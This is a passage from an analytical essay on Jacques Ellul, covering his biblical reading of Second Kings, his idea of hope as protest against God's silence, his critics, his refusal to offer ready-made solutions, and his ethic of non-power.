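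Ellul seems to have known this. In *What I Believe*, part of a series of books by different authors under that title, he says that he trusts in the word because God created the world and revealed himself by speaking, which is a reason only for someone who already believes it. Neville reports that Ellul avoided any general theory of dialectic and claimed to have learned dialectic from the Bible. One of Ellul's examples is the apostle Paul, who teaches that salvation is a gift and also tells his readers to work at it. In *The Politics of God and the Politics of Man*, Ellul approves of the prophet Elisha for not trying to convince people who did not believe him. The argument therefore seems to be a confession of faith in the form of an argument. Readers can still test its first two steps without sharing his faith, since these are claims about society.

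Ellul's belief in human weakness comes from the doctrine of sin. In the introduction to the same book, he distinguishes independence from freedom. In his view, people make their own decisions and God doesn't force them, but their bodies, passions and societies control them, so a human being is "the slave of everything save God". Christianity Today's *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul* describes the same teaching in his ethics, that people have no hope from within their own situation and only Christ makes their release possible.

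This doctrine supports his claim about God in a way that his sociology could not. In Ellul's view, even if people made great sacrifices to dismantle the technological system, they would still be in bondage, and would presumably soon find something else to serve. But the doctrine applies as much to Israel in the ninth century BC as to a modern technological society. If it is true, people needed God to free them long before there was a technological system, so the claim that the system is closed adds little. That claim alone doesn't show that people need God if the doctrine is false.

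An unbeliever who accepts the first four steps is left with no exit. He would do better to reject the second step, which the evidence doesn't support in its strict form, and to treat the system as something people might still redirect, with great difficulty. He can also keep part of Ellul's method. *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (*Futures*, 2012) argues that Ellul is less fatalistic than his critics suppose and compares his dialectic to the "mindfulness" recommended by the organisational theorist Karl Weick. In practice this could mean holding on to some standard not derived from efficiency, as a ward sister does when she keeps long visiting hours even though shorter ones would be more efficient. But companies now teach mindfulness to make their staff more productive, as Ellul's theory would lead us to expect.

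### Kings and prophets

Ellul thought liberation had to come from God, but he did not conclude that people could only wait for it. In his 1979 interviews he said he had thought that only the strength of the Holy Spirit could help us out of the crisis of our civilisation, and that he had therefore looked to Christians to commit themselves to changing society. He works out how God might act through people in his study of the Second Book of Kings, which describes the decline of the kingdoms of Israel and Judah.

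According to Ellul, God in these stories almost always works through human beings, who need not be believers, and he never compels them to carry out his will. Kings and generals act for their own reasons. Most of what they do comes to nothing, but some of it turns out to be what God wanted, as people discover only afterwards. Sometimes nobody's choices fit God's plan, so he changes it. Ellul's example, from an earlier book of the Bible, is the people of Israel asking for a king. They want one because neighbouring nations have one, and because a monarchy would be more efficient and secure. God objects and warns them of taxes, conscription and arbitrary police. They insist, so he gives way and later uses the monarchy, since Christ descends from King David.

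The prophet stands between God's decision and the king's. Ellul says in *Anarchy and Christianity* that every king in these books had a prophet, usually a severe critic of the king's actions. The prophet tells people what God intends and what they themselves are really doing. Ellul says the prophet can "bend or provoke" but that "there is no necessity or determination", and that several outcomes remain possible. The prophet's hearers can always dismiss his words as a myth, a mistake or a prophecy made up after the event. Ellul thinks God deliberately leaves them this freedom, because nobody could refuse God if he appeared in person.

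In the stranger case of Hazael, God tells the prophet Elijah to anoint Hazael king of Syria so that he will punish Israel. Elijah never does it, and God puts off the punishment when Ahab, the worst of Israel's kings, repents. A dozen or so years later, Elijah's successor, Elisha, chooses his own moment to go to Damascus, which Ellul calls "calculated opportunism". The Syrian king has fallen ill and happens to send Hazael to ask the prophet whether he will recover. Elisha weeps because he can see what Hazael will do to Israel, and tells him that he will be king. The next day Hazael smothers the king with a wet cloth. Ellul insists that Hazael acted out of ambition after hearing that he could have the throne, not out of obedience to God.

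The case supports Ellul's view that human choices matter to the timing of events, since Ahab's repentance changed when the punishment came and Elisha himself chose when to visit. It is less convincing as evidence that outcomes are open, because Elisha foretold that Hazael would take the throne and ravage Israel, and Hazael did both. No one gained freedom as a result. Hazael's story shows that God can act through a man who is unaware of it, but it shows nothing more about how God might free people from a technological system.

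The siege of Samaria is closer to a liberation. The Syrians have surrounded the city, and the famine is so bad that a woman tells King Joram she has eaten her own son. When she asks him for help, he replies that he can't give it if God doesn't. Ellul admits that this is correct theology but condemns the king for using God's power as an excuse for his own inaction. Elisha announces that there will be cheap flour at the city gate the next day, without telling anyone how to get it. In the biblical story, God makes the Syrians hear the noise of an approaching army, and they run away. Four lepers at the city gate expect to starve if they stay and think the Syrians might spare them, so they walk into the enemy camp. They find it deserted and tell the king, who suspects a trap and sends two men to look. God delivers the city, but its people eat the next day partly because the lepers went out and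 came back to tell them.

### Whether reform is pointless

Robert Wauzzinski, an American Christian, had thought Ellul a determinist, but after reading Ellul's theological books he decided that this charge was "superficial". He still thought those books had a fault. Ellul describes the evil of technique with hundreds of examples from ordinary life, but gives hardly any examples of freedom and harmony. Ellul also says there can be no Christian factory and no Christian philosophy. Wauzzinski concludes that Ellul offers hope for history but not in it. If he is right, someone who wants to improve a factory can expect no help from either Ellul's work on technique or his theology, and reform seems pointless.

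Wauzzinski traces the fault to the dialectic. Ellul makes technical necessity almost unbeatable, so he needs an equally large freedom to oppose it, and Wauzzinski thinks he borrowed one from the secular ideal of people who make their own laws. Wauzzinski calls this combination of two complete and incompatible outlooks "methodological schizophrenia". He would replace both with responsibility, meaning that people answer to God for how they manage machines, as they do for everything else. The charge of borrowing is hard to accept, because Ellul holds that a person independent of God is a slave and that freedom comes only through obedience to God, which is close to the opposite of the secular ideal.

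John Boli-Bennett had made a related complaint in 1980, in his essay *The Absolute Dialectics of Jacques Ellul*. An absolute dialectic rules out gradual change, such as the father trusting his daughter a little more this year and watching her a little less. If technique is total and God is wholly other than it, neither can partly give way to the other, yet reformers work by degrees. A factory that has stopped employing children would be as much a part of technique as one that still does. An absolute opposition also fails Ellul's own test, since he requires the opposed terms to change each other over time.

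Van Vleet generally defends Ellul by arguing that critics who find him fatalistic have read only one of his two series of books. This doesn't answer Wauzzinski, who read both. Van Vleet is more helpful when he explains that, for Ellul, a person who lives by the Spirit can be free now, under capitalism or any other economic system, without waiting for the system to fall. But this freedom is for individuals, and it may leave factories unchanged.

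Other readers reply more directly. Hanks (2010) points out that Ellul wanted people to do the small technical tasks of politics carefully, although their results are limited, and that he objected to treating politics as a source of salvation. Gill quotes a similar claim from Ellul's ethics, that once people stop giving anything in society absolute value, everything in it may serve God's kingdom. The theologian Daniel Clendenin, whom Neville cites, says that Ellul thought the world was lost but also loved by God, and that readers who forget this either bless everything in it or condemn it and withdraw. On this evidence, Ellul did not think reform was pointless. Wauzzinski is still right about the missing examples, and Ellul's biblical examples do not fill the gap. Ellul himself remarks that with the prophet there is "no progress", since Syria soon went back to war with Israel after Elisha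 cured a Syrian general of leprosy.

### Useless servants

Ellul raised the objection against himself in a postscript to the same book, a postscript he called a meditation on "inutility", or uselessness. If God's purpose is certain to succeed, he asks, what is the use of anything people do? He says that prayer, good works, human wisdom and preaching are each commanded by God and yet each a useless service. The phrase comes from Jesus, who told his disciples to call themselves unworthy servants after they had done everything they were ordered to do. Ellul stresses the word "after". A person may call his work useless once he has finished it, but "the judgment of uselessness is no excuse for inaction."

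This clears Ellul of quietism, at least as a matter of doctrine, but it does much less to clear him of fatalism. He writes that if none of the people in the Second Book of Kings had made their decisions, Israel and Judah would still have gone into exile and God would still have carried out his plan. "Nothing would have been different in the facts, in what we call history." He extends this to the present, saying that history would look much the same if Christians stopped praying and preaching. Only freedom would be missing, and he thinks freedom changes the quality of everything but the quantity of nothing. This passage comes very close to fatalism, at least about public events.

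The postscript also conflicts with the introduction to the same book, where God alters his plans because Israel demands a king. Without a monarchy, Israel's actual history would have been different. Ellul could say that God fixes the final outcome and people affect how it is reached, which seems to be the best account of the book as a whole. This agrees with the view Neville reports from "On Dialectic", that God's reign doesn't grow inevitably out of history but takes history up instead of erasing it. The postscript goes further than this view allows. Gill warns that Ellul habitually exaggerates, partly because of his dialectical method, and the postscript may be an example, though Ellul chose to end the book with it.

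Some readers think the certainty of the end makes people bolder. Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, argues that Ellul gives more weight to the present and makes political action more radical by relieving people of final responsibility for history. This is plausible, since a clerk who doesn't think his country's future depends on him may find it easier to refuse an order. That relief could also make people careless about how their actions affect others. Elisha, at least, was not careless in Damascus, where he wept before telling Hazael that he would be king.

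## What Ellul means by hope

By "hope", Ellul meant looking to God for liberation without receiving an answer. He thought people must now do this because God had stopped speaking to modern society, whereas Elisha already knew what God intended when he went to Damascus. Readers who take "hope" in its ordinary sense are likely to misjudge whether Ellul was a fatalist.

French has two words for hope, *espoir* and *espérance*, which dictionaries treat as near synonyms but Ellul distinguished. Patrick Troude-Chastenet (2019), in *The One in Which I Put All My Heart*, explains that for Ellul *espoir* means the worst can still be avoided, while *espérance* begins when the worst is certain. A fisherman's wife whose husband's boat is a day late has *espoir*, since boats are often late. Once his body has washed ashore, she has no *espoir*. If she then holds God to his promise to raise the dead, and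 is angry with him for taking so long, she has *espérance*.

### A book that changed its subject

In the preface to *Hope in Time of Abandonment*, Ellul says he had wanted for years to write about "The Age of Abandonment", because he thought society and the church had reached the point at which God turns his back. When he began, he found himself writing about hope instead and could not explain why, since his analysis of society had not changed. In his introduction to the 2012 reprint, David Gill adds that Ellul's sociological studies and personal troubles had both led him towards despair, and that hope came to him at the lowest point. *Hope in Time of Abandonment* was Ellul's favourite among his books.

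The change was probably less sudden than this suggests. Troude-Chastenet notes that Ellul had begun writing about hope for his ethics in 1960. In a short essay, *How I Discovered Hope* (1980), Ellul traces his discovery much further back, to a day when he was reading chapter 8 of Paul's Letter to the Romans. He had read it many times, but this time it became a truth he could no longer question, and he counted the experience as a step in his conversion.

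Ellul took three themes from the chapter: freedom, the sufferings of the present, and the salvation of the world. He says that those whom Christ frees from sin should struggle for the material and political liberation of everyone else. He did not think this struggle was the most important thing, because people who gain only material freedom always rebuild the constraints they escaped. Even those who are free in Christ keep losing their freedom and have to receive it again. Paul also ties human beings to the whole suffering creation, and Ellul concluded that God would not save him alone. He says this conclusion led him into political and social work.

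Whatever the origin of this hope, it did not change Ellul's forecast. A new forecast would have required him to revise his account of the technological system, and he left it as it was. *Hope in Time of Abandonment* therefore gives readers who found his sociology fatalist no reason to expect better results from human effort, but it does offer them a different reason to make the effort.

### Signs of a society without hope

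Lawrence Terlizzese (2005), in *Hope in the Thought of Jacques Ellul*, considers hope the idea that unites all of Ellul's thought, and says we must understand its absence before we can understand hope. Ellul also begins with the absence of hope. An early review in *Christianity Today* lists the features of the age that he describes in his first two chapters, including a closed world, an outbreak of irrationality, sadness among the young, perverted values, speech that has lost its meaning, intellectual sterility, scorn, suspicion and derision.

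A blog post, *A Society Without Hope* (2012), explains some of these. People who face rigid institutions and technological problems turn to magic, the occult and dreams. In an age of scorn, the victor wants to destroy his opponent inwardly as well as conquer him. The Soviet show trials of the 1930s are a fair example, since Stalin could have had his old comrades shot quietly but first made them confess in public that they were traitors. In an age of suspicion, nobody takes anything at face value. Gill says that Ellul traced this habit mainly to Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who taught their readers to look behind what people say for class interest, the will to power or an unconscious wish.

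These observations are often sharp, but they may not be signs of hopelessness. Marx was as suspicious as anyone, yet he expected a classless society. People consulted astrologers in ages that Ellul does not regard as abandoned. Ellul's own terms raise another difficulty. He wrote during almost three decades of rising wages in France, when many people had plenty of espoir. He could reply that they had no espérance, and he did think that technological society leaves no room for it. But if cheerful people can lack espérance as completely as sad ones, we can learn little from the sadness of the young about whether a society has it.

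### God's silence

Ellul believed that God is alive but silent. Individuals may still experience him, but he is absent from the history of their societies. Ellul thought that some American theologians of the 1960s had noticed this absence but were wrong to conclude that God was dead. According to Troude-Chastenet, Ellul's explanation is that modern people believe technique will let them meet all their needs by themselves, so God leaves them to face their destiny. Ellul thought the church was in the same position because it had conformed to the world. In *Hope as Provocation*, Charles Ringma (2023) quotes Ellul's description of the church's true master as "the archangel of mediocrity", along with his insistence that Christ cannot abandon the church for good.

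This makes Ellul's position bleaker than his argument for the Transcendent would be by itself. If only God can contradict the technological system, and God is not speaking to the society that lives in it, then nothing contradicts it at present.

Terlizzese qualifies this by noting that Ellul distinguished reality from truth and affirmed abandonment only as reality, a description of how things are at the moment. For Ellul, truth is the hope that Christians have in Jesus Christ, which they have to assert against the facts. Terlizzese thinks Ellul presented the harsh facts to provoke hope in complacent believers. A doctor may describe a smoker's lungs in detail for a similar purpose, but the doctor wants the smoker to change the facts by quitting, whereas Ellul wants his readers to turn to God even though God isn't answering.

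### The end of expectations

Ellul called espoir "the curse of man". Troude-Chastenet reports that his most terrible example was the murder of the European Jews. Ellul thought espoir had helped to make it possible, presumably because people who believe the worst can still be avoided do not resist it. The Warsaw ghetto offers some support for this. In the summer of 1942 the Germans deported about 265,000 people from it to the death camp at Treblinka, and the survivors who rose in April 1943 mostly did not expect to live. But the Germans had told the deported that they would be resettled, and the ghetto had hardly any weapons before the deportations. The lie and the lack of weapons did much more to prevent resistance than any human tendency to optimism.

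Ellul also had a theological reason. According to Ringma, he held that people with hopes of their own feel no need for the hope that is in Christ. They rely on a political system, technology or their own achievements, and stop only when these fail. Ellul therefore thinks hope begins when knowing and acting have become impossible, and he calls it "the passion for the impossible".

Ellul's argument is persuasive about people who treat a party or an invention as their saviour, but the two attitudes are compatible more often than he implies. A woman may trust her surgeon and also pray on the morning of the operation. If the surgeon later says he can do nothing more, she will find out whether her prayers rested on anything besides his skill. But she did not have to distrust him in order to pray, and the surgery was not a curse.

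### Arguing with God

For Ellul, hope is a protest against God's silence, made to God and based on what God has promised. He asks people who have lost every expectation to protest rather than submit in weary resignation. Ringma quotes him as saying that when God turns away, "he has to be made to turn back to us again". Ellul wants Christians to rouse God, and he does not think they must always begin by looking for some sin of their own to repent of.

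The Bible has many precedents. Jacob wrestles all night with a stranger and won't let him go without a blessing. The speakers of Psalm 44 ask God why he is asleep. After the Israelites worship a golden calf, Moses reminds God of what he swore to Abraham, and God gives up his plan to destroy them. The last story also shows why people can complain about God's silence even if they caused it by rejecting him. Moses appeals to God's promise without claiming that Israel is innocent, just as a tenant who is behind on rent can still hold the landlord to a promise to mend the roof.

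It is less clear who can make this protest. Ellul describes hope as a gift that comes through Christ and the Holy Spirit, and also as something a person decides to do. Gill says Ellul saw it as a choice in the present, whereas Aristotle or Thomas Aquinas might have seen it as a habit that people strengthen by practice. If hope is purely a gift, those who haven't received it can only wait, which would be a kind of fatalism about hope itself. If it is purely a choice, Ellul needs the Spirit less than he says. He probably meant both, following Barth's idea that people decide freely within God's free decision. His claim that God still speaks to individuals at least allows the gift to reach them during the silence.

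The protest counts strongly against the charge that Ellul was a fatalist, because he thinks that even God's decisions can change and that human beings can prompt God to change them. This is hard to reconcile with the postscript to *The Politics of God and the Politics of Man*, where he says that history would look much the same if Christians stopped praying. He published that book in 1966 and *Hope in Time of Abandonment* six years later. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that God's return would alter people's freedom without changing the visible course of events. On the second interpretation, the later book answers the charge of fatalism about freedom but not about history.

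### Waiting, prayer and realism

Ellul says that hope consists of three practices: waiting, prayer and realism. The reviewer for Christianity Today calls them psychic, spiritual and intellectual.

Ellul's "wide-awake waiting" means staying alert for God to act. People who wait this way do not demand an instant answer, but they also do not accept a substitute, because he thinks that nothing human beings do can fill the void God has left. For example, a congregation that had been shrinking for twenty years could hire a consultant and a band, double its attendance and announce that God had returned. If it followed Ellul, it would presumably keep meeting and reading the Bible, and admit that it had heard nothing from God. The reviewer notes that Ellul criticized facile testimonies to God's intervention and overly concrete readings of biblical promises, both of which he thought were ways of escaping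 the problem.

The same people demand in prayer that God speak again. The congregation would keep asking for God's presence in the church and the world. Ringma stresses that these are not requests to satisfy private needs. A person can both wait and demand, as the widow in one of Jesus' parables does. She has no power over the judge who ignores her case, but she keeps going back to him until he gives in.

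Realism is the effort to see society as it is, without ideals that soften the picture. Ellul explains it with an analogy, praised by Gill, of an ocean with waves on its surface, currents below them, and still water in its depths. The waves are the events of the day, the currents are the main movements of a society over many years, and the depths are the questions of metaphysics. Ellul wants people to study the currents. Someone worried about housing, for instance, would spend little time on the minister's resignation or the nature of human dwelling, and much more on why rents had risen faster than wages for thirty years. Ellul's books on technique are presumably meant as studies of this kind, which would make writing them an act of hope.

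Of these practices, only realism gives people much to do in society, and most of that is thinking. The Christianity Today reviewer admired the book as an attack on utopian politics but found Ellul "rather weak about the practical aspects" of his own kind of hope. He concluded, "The diagnosis is good, but the cure looks a little too protracted." That seems fair to this book. Ellul meant to work out the conduct that follows from hope in his volumes on the ethics of freedom, and Gill warns that readers need those volumes for the full picture. Ellul's account of conduct also includes non-power, the decision not to use a power one has.

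### Hope's pessimism

In the 1964 foreword, Ellul denied being a pessimist. In *Hope in Time of Abandonment* he refers to his "known pessimism" but also says he is far from being without hope. He could say both because he thought that hoping makes people pessimistic. *Hope & Abandonment in the Bible*, a study of the book's scriptural basis, quotes his explanation that hope assigns us our place, and that this place is so far from God that only hope is still possible. Someone who expects nothing from God will not notice that distance.

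Ellul arrived at the phrase "pessimism of hope" by disagreeing with two contemporaries. Emmanuel Mounier, a French Catholic, had recommended a "tragic optimism", and Denis de Rougemont, a Swiss Protestant, an "active pessimism". Troude-Chastenet reports that Ellul declined both because optimism and pessimism are human feelings. Ellul wanted something that didn't depend on circumstances, as these feelings do.

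Ellul's practical objection to optimism and despair is that both make people passive. Suppose two men each find a lump under the arm. One is sure it's nothing and the other is sure it will kill him, so neither sees a doctor. Ellul found the same passivity in politics, among people who trust progress to solve their problems and people who think the problems have no solution. He wants people to take the danger as seriously as the second man does and still act.

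But most people who go to the doctor with a lump are neither confident nor desperate. They think it might be serious and that treatment might help. This is a moderate form of espoir, and it leads to a great deal of useful action. Ellul's argument shows that certainty of either kind can make people idle, but to condemn espoir as a whole, he would also need to show that estimating one's chances does.

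### The last things

Ellul believed that the kingdom of God, the state of things in which God's will is done, comes to Christians on God's initiative, not through gradual progress in history. He writes of it as "bursting violently" into the present. Gervais describes him as rejecting any view on which history moves towards a goal. People who expect perfection only from God's final act have no reason to worship a party or a plan that promises it sooner, and Gill counts this among the ways in which hope makes them free.

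For Ellul, God's final act does not wipe out what human beings have made. In *The Meaning of the City*, he notes that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city. Cain builds the first city in revolt against God, and at the end God gives people a new Jerusalem instead of sending them back to Eden. Ellul applied the same idea to individual lives, using a passage in which Paul says that fire will test what each person has built. Gold survives and straw burns, but the builder whose work burns is still saved. Nobody knows in advance which works God will keep. In an interview in the *Ellul Forum*, Mark Baker quotes Ellul's remark that they may be the very acts Ellul had thought indifferent.

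Ellul's belief that human works can survive in the new Jerusalem helps him against the charge of theological fatalism. God guarantees a new creation, but what goes into it depends partly on what people have done, so their actions affect the end. The belief helps less against the charge that his theory of technology is fatalist, because a work may survive in the new Jerusalem without having changed anything in this world.

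From the mid-1960s Ellul also held that God will save everyone. His main argument, as Troude-Chastenet summarises it, is that if God is love, he cannot condemn any of his creatures without admitting that Jesus died in vain. Ellul therefore called hell a "possible impossibility", a phrase he took from Barth. It is possible because God can do anything, but impossible because of what God is like. In the 1980 essay Ellul also argues that because God is almighty, nothing can separate anyone from God's love, including the person's own refusal.

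Ellul also claims to find universal salvation in Romans 8, where creation waits for the children of God to be revealed. He thinks the revelation will be that everyone is a child of God. The text does not obviously support him, since a few verses earlier Paul identifies God's children as those who are led by the Spirit. His argument from God's love is stronger, though a critic can answer that a loving God might respect a person's refusal. Ellul conceded something to such critics when he repeated Barth's remark that one must be mad to teach universal salvation and impious not to believe it.

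If God will save everyone regardless of what they do, people may wonder why they should do anything. Troude-Chastenet replies on Ellul's behalf that Protestants have long believed in salvation by grace alone without sinking into quietism, as the sociologist Max Weber showed. But Weber thought Calvinists worked hard because they were anxious to know whether God had chosen them. People who share Ellul's belief in universal salvation don't have that anxiety, so Ellul needs a different motive. He thinks people do good out of gratitude to God for having already saved them.

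Ellul gives Christians a particular task in the meantime. Ringma quotes his instruction to "act at every moment as if this moment were the last". Gill explains that Ellul asked them to act as signs of the future God has promised, not to manage or reform the world as a whole. A shopkeeper acts as such a sign by cancelling a poor customer's debt because nobody will owe anything in God's kingdom, whether or not this reduces poverty in the town. Troude-Chastenet adds that, for Ellul, Christians must act as if God did not exist and everything depended on them. This can hardly apply to prayer, but it means the shopkeeper must not rely on God to provide the customer's next meal.

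### Whether Scripture supports a general abandonment

The Bible contains periods in which God is silent. The First Book of Samuel opens in one, and the prophet Amos threatens Israel with a famine of hearing God's words. Ellul remarked in an interview that the Old Testament holds some seven or eight hundred pages of God's words for about 1,400 years, so silence is usual. The remark makes his claim easier to believe but less interesting. If God is usually silent, his silence since 1945 needs no special explanation, and we have no particular reason to attribute it to technique.

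The biblical cases also differ from Ellul's. Amos spoke to a people who had a covenant with God, and he said that God had sent him to tell them. Ellul never claimed such authority, and inferred the abandonment of a whole civilisation, including its church, from what he saw around him. *Hope & Abandonment in the Bible* cites the theologian Bernard Rordorf, who calls this "a theological judgement on an historical reality". An atheist who accepted all of Ellul's observations would have a simpler explanation for the silence, which is that there is no God. Christians can object that Jesus promised to be with his followers until the end of the age. Ellul denied that this promise rules out abandonment and said that Christians are abandoned "in God", as Jesus was on the cross. That allows for a general abandonment in the modern world but does not show that one has occurred.

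*Hope & Abandonment in the Bible* also criticizes Ellul for an "astonishing silence" about the biblical words themselves. He studied biblical terms closely elsewhere, but in his book on hope he examined none of the Hebrew or Greek words for hope and put the Hebrew for abandonment in a footnote. The footnote comes from André Neher, a French Jewish scholar who wrote about God's silence in the Bible and at Auschwitz. Neher observed that *nehama* can mean both God's repentance and consolation, and that *azav* can mean both abandoning and gathering in. He concluded that in the Bible failure and hope are simultaneous. The study argues that Ellul should have made much more of this, since it would mean that people who protest against God's absence are appealing to a God who already intends to console them.

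Such arguments from vocabulary are weaker than they look, because one word can name two different acts. The English verb "dust", for example, can mean either removing powder or sprinkling it. The biblical stories give Ellul firmer support. In a single chapter of First Samuel, God says that he regrets making Saul king, and the prophet Samuel says that God never regrets anything. The study cites Samuel's denial as evidence that even biblical writers found the idea of a repentant God intolerable. They still kept the idea in the text, and Ellul's protest depends on it.

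The study also finds it paradoxical that Ellul relied so heavily on a distinction between two French words. Paul had only one Greek word for hope, but he still needed the distinction when he wrote that Abraham, who was about a hundred years old and had been promised a son, hoped against hope. Abraham had lost any ordinary hope of becoming a father at his age, but he still trusted the promise. Scripture therefore supports Ellul's idea of hope rather better than it supports his claim that God has abandoned the modern world.

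### Whether such a hope can guide action

Ellul's account combines two hopes. One is that God will end his silence. Troude-Chastenet, following the Ellul scholar Frédéric Rognon, says that Ellul, unlike the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, did not believe that God's promise was certain to be fulfilled. The other hope is that everyone will be saved at the end of history, and in the 1980 essay Ellul calls his certainty about this "indestructible". Neither hope has a date, so God's silence could last for centuries without proving the first wrong, and no event within history could disprove the second.

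People can still act on a hope of this sort. It can keep them working after the evidence has turned against them, when those who relied on their chances of success have given up. It can also help them decide what to refuse. Gill quotes Ellul's formula that hope makes everything in this world relative and then requires "a total seriousness applied to the relative". Someone who believes this won't lie or kill for a political cause, because no cause is final, but will still do routine political work such as attending committee meetings. Terlizzese thinks the central problem for Ellul was how to keep personal meaning in a world organised by collective necessity. Ellul's hope is a good answer to that problem.

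Hope in Ellul's sense gives much less help to people who have already decided to act and must choose between two decent courses. Suppose a village has one day before a flood, and enough people either to raise the river bank or to dig a channel, but not both. Hope will keep them working when the water is at their knees, and realism will make them look honestly at the river. But the two jobs are equally good signs of God's kingdom, so the villagers have to ask which is more likely to keep the water out. That is a question about efficiency, the standard from which Ellul most wanted to free them.

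## Why Ellul refused to offer solutions, and what he proposed anyway

For most of his career, Ellul refused to offer his readers solutions. He thought that a ready-made solution was itself a piece of technique, that it took a decision away from the person who ought to make it, and that people act only when they can see no way out. Many readers instead took his refusal as proof that he thought nothing could be done. He still made many proposals, including, in 1982, a programme for a revolution.

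### Ready-made solutions

Gill quotes Ellul as refusing to offer "pre-fabricated socio-political solutions". The word "pre-fabricated" is important because, for Ellul, technique spreads through solutions worked out in advance. Someone compares the alternatives, picks the one with the best results, and writes it down so that others can apply it without repeating the reasoning. If Ellul had published a ten-point plan for leaving the technological system, readers would have judged each point by its efficiency and specialists would have set about improving it.

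Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to report on the environmental effects of their major projects. In an essay on Ellul that Autonomies reprints, the American political theorist John Schaar observed in the early 1980s that writing these reports had become a speciality that gave work to lawyers, technicians and officials but did little for the environment. He was too harsh, since judges have halted dams and roads because the report was missing or inadequate. But he was right that a reform meant to restrain technical projects had created a new technical profession.

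However, as a general reason for silence, this would rule out almost any advice, including Ellul's own advice to study long-term currents instead of the day's news, because almost all advice is technique by his definition. Willem Vanderburg suggests a better reason in his second preface to Ellul's radio interviews. He says Ellul was horrified that Marx's explanation of history became the basis for totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century. That is a good reason for an author not to want disciples. But Marx had also declined to draw up plans, joking that he did not write recipes for the cook-shops of the future, and his followers drew up plans anyway.

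### The reader's decision

Ellul also believed that borrowed solutions do people little good. In a 1970 article that Gill quotes, Ellul says that a Christian reaches a practical position only by deciding while he feels the contradiction between his faith and the world, never by adhering to a system. When Gill interviewed him for *Christianity Today* and asked why he didn't spell out Christ's ethic in more detail, Ellul answered that people could turn his directions into a rigid system, and he wanted them to obey freely first.

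He tried this approach after the war, when he and his friend Jean Bosc started an Association of Protestant Professionals, with separate groups for different occupations. Theologians told each group what the Bible said and left the members to work out what to do. A businessman might ask the others to discuss a venture he was considering. Ellul told Gill that this was easier for doctors and nurses than for business people, and that the groups of bankers and insurance agents never went very well. Most groups met from 1947 to 1953, but the doctors' and teachers' groups were still meeting at the time of the interview, about thirty years later.

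The difference may come from the work itself. A doctor can decide to sit longer with a dying patient, but a banker who would like to lend to poor families at a loss still has shareholders and competitors. If so, Ellul's method suits people who already have some freedom to decide, and according to his sociology such people are becoming rarer.

Ellul was right that nobody becomes free by following orders, but a writer can propose solutions without ordering anyone to adopt them. A patient whose surgeon describes three possible operations has more to decide than one who hears only that her condition is serious. Respect for the reader's decision is a reason not to give orders, and perhaps not to build a complete system, but it doesn't justify withholding the options.

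### Deadlock as a spur to action

Ellul gave his most revealing reason for refusing to offer solutions in an interview that David Menninger published in 1975. In the passage Gill quotes, Ellul agrees with Marx that people who believe things will resolve themselves do nothing, while people who see an absolute deadlock try to do something. He says Marx described the workers' situation as tragic and without resolution because he knew that a worker who saw it that way would start to look for a way out, and Ellul adds that "he'll find it." Ellul says his own books describe what will happen as long as people stay passive, and that "it's not a question of metaphysical fatalism." He says people who decide to act have only a few ways to intervene, but can still change the course of society.

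This denies fatalism more plainly than the 1964 foreword does, and it explains how someone who wasn't a fatalist could write books that sound fatalistic. The appeal to Marx is doubtful, though. Marx thought capitalism would give the workers no lasting relief, but he did not tell them their situation had no resolution. *The Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, calls the workers' victory inevitable and ends by saying that they have a world to win. Ellul's account of the present is also grim, but it lacks their confidence about the outcome, so he cannot cite Marx's success with readers as evidence that deadlock alone will move them.

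The Austrian village of Marienthal suggests that people in a deadlock often don't rebel. Its one factory closed around 1930, and most families were living on unemployment relief when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied them in 1931 and 1932. The villagers had every reason to think they were in a deadlock, but instead of rebelling, they took less part in politics than before. They also borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library, although they had all day to read and the library had stopped charging.

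The four lepers at the gate of Samaria were in a deadlock too, but they had one thing left to try that might work. The unemployed of Marienthal had mostly tried everything they could think of. A deadlock seems to move people to act when they can still see an untried option, and to exhaust them when they can't. Ellul told Menninger that such options exist, but he rarely identifies them in his books on technique, which describe the obstacles at length.

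Gill suggests that Ellul exaggerated to provoke a response that might still save the situation. This makes Ellul's position more awkward, because an author who decides how bleak to be by calculating the effect on his readers is using a technique on them and no longer leaves the decision entirely to them. Ellul could reply that he described what he saw. He would probably be sincere, but he could then no longer claim that he portrayed a deadlock because deadlock makes people act.

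### Non-power

In his later ethics, Ellul most consistently recommended non-power, the decision not to use a power one has. A person or group must first be able to do something, then judge whether to do it by some standard other than whether it works, decline to do it, and accept what they lose by declining. Non-power therefore differs from powerlessness, and from giving up one method for a better one, which is an ordinary technical choice.

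Ellul found his model in the story of Jesus in the wilderness. Jesus has fasted for forty days when the devil suggests that he turn stones into bread. He has the power to do it, as he shows later in the Gospels when he feeds thousands from a few loaves. But he judges the suggestion by Scripture, answers that man does not live by bread alone, and stays hungry. Gill reports that for Ellul the bread represents every natural need, including sex and material goods. When Jesus later refuses the kingdoms of the world, Ellul takes him to be refusing all domination, political or economic.

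A librarian could do something similar on a small scale. Her new lending system can keep a permanent record of what each reader borrows, which would help her choose new books and trace missing ones. She decides that nobody should have to wonder who knows what they read, so she sets it to erase each loan when the book is returned. She has given up an ability that a colleague with a more limited system never had. As a result, some of her purchases go unread and a few more books disappear.

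Non-power is a better response than a programme to the problem Ellul's sociology describes. People who practise it choose not to do some things they could do, and so reject the assumption that whatever can be done must be done, which Ellul saw in Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb. They need no organisation or special method. But those who decline usually lose out while their rivals gain, as a mill owner would have if he had shortened the working day on his own.

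A whole country can refuse a technology, as Austria did when it voted not to start its nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf. That came close to non-power, because the Austrians had paid for a reactor they could have used. But nearly half the voters wanted to start it, and the majority made them share the sacrifice. Non-power on this scale requires some people to use power over others, at least through the ballot, and it is hard to see how Ellul could avoid this.

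### The necessary revolution

Ellul told Vanderburg that revolution had been the central issue of his youth and had stayed central since. Ellul (1948), in *Presence in the Modern World*, was already writing about a "necessary revolution", meaning one that was needed rather than inevitable. He dismissed the revolutions that communists and fascists wanted as superficial, and he thought the essential characteristic of the age was its incapacity for revolution.

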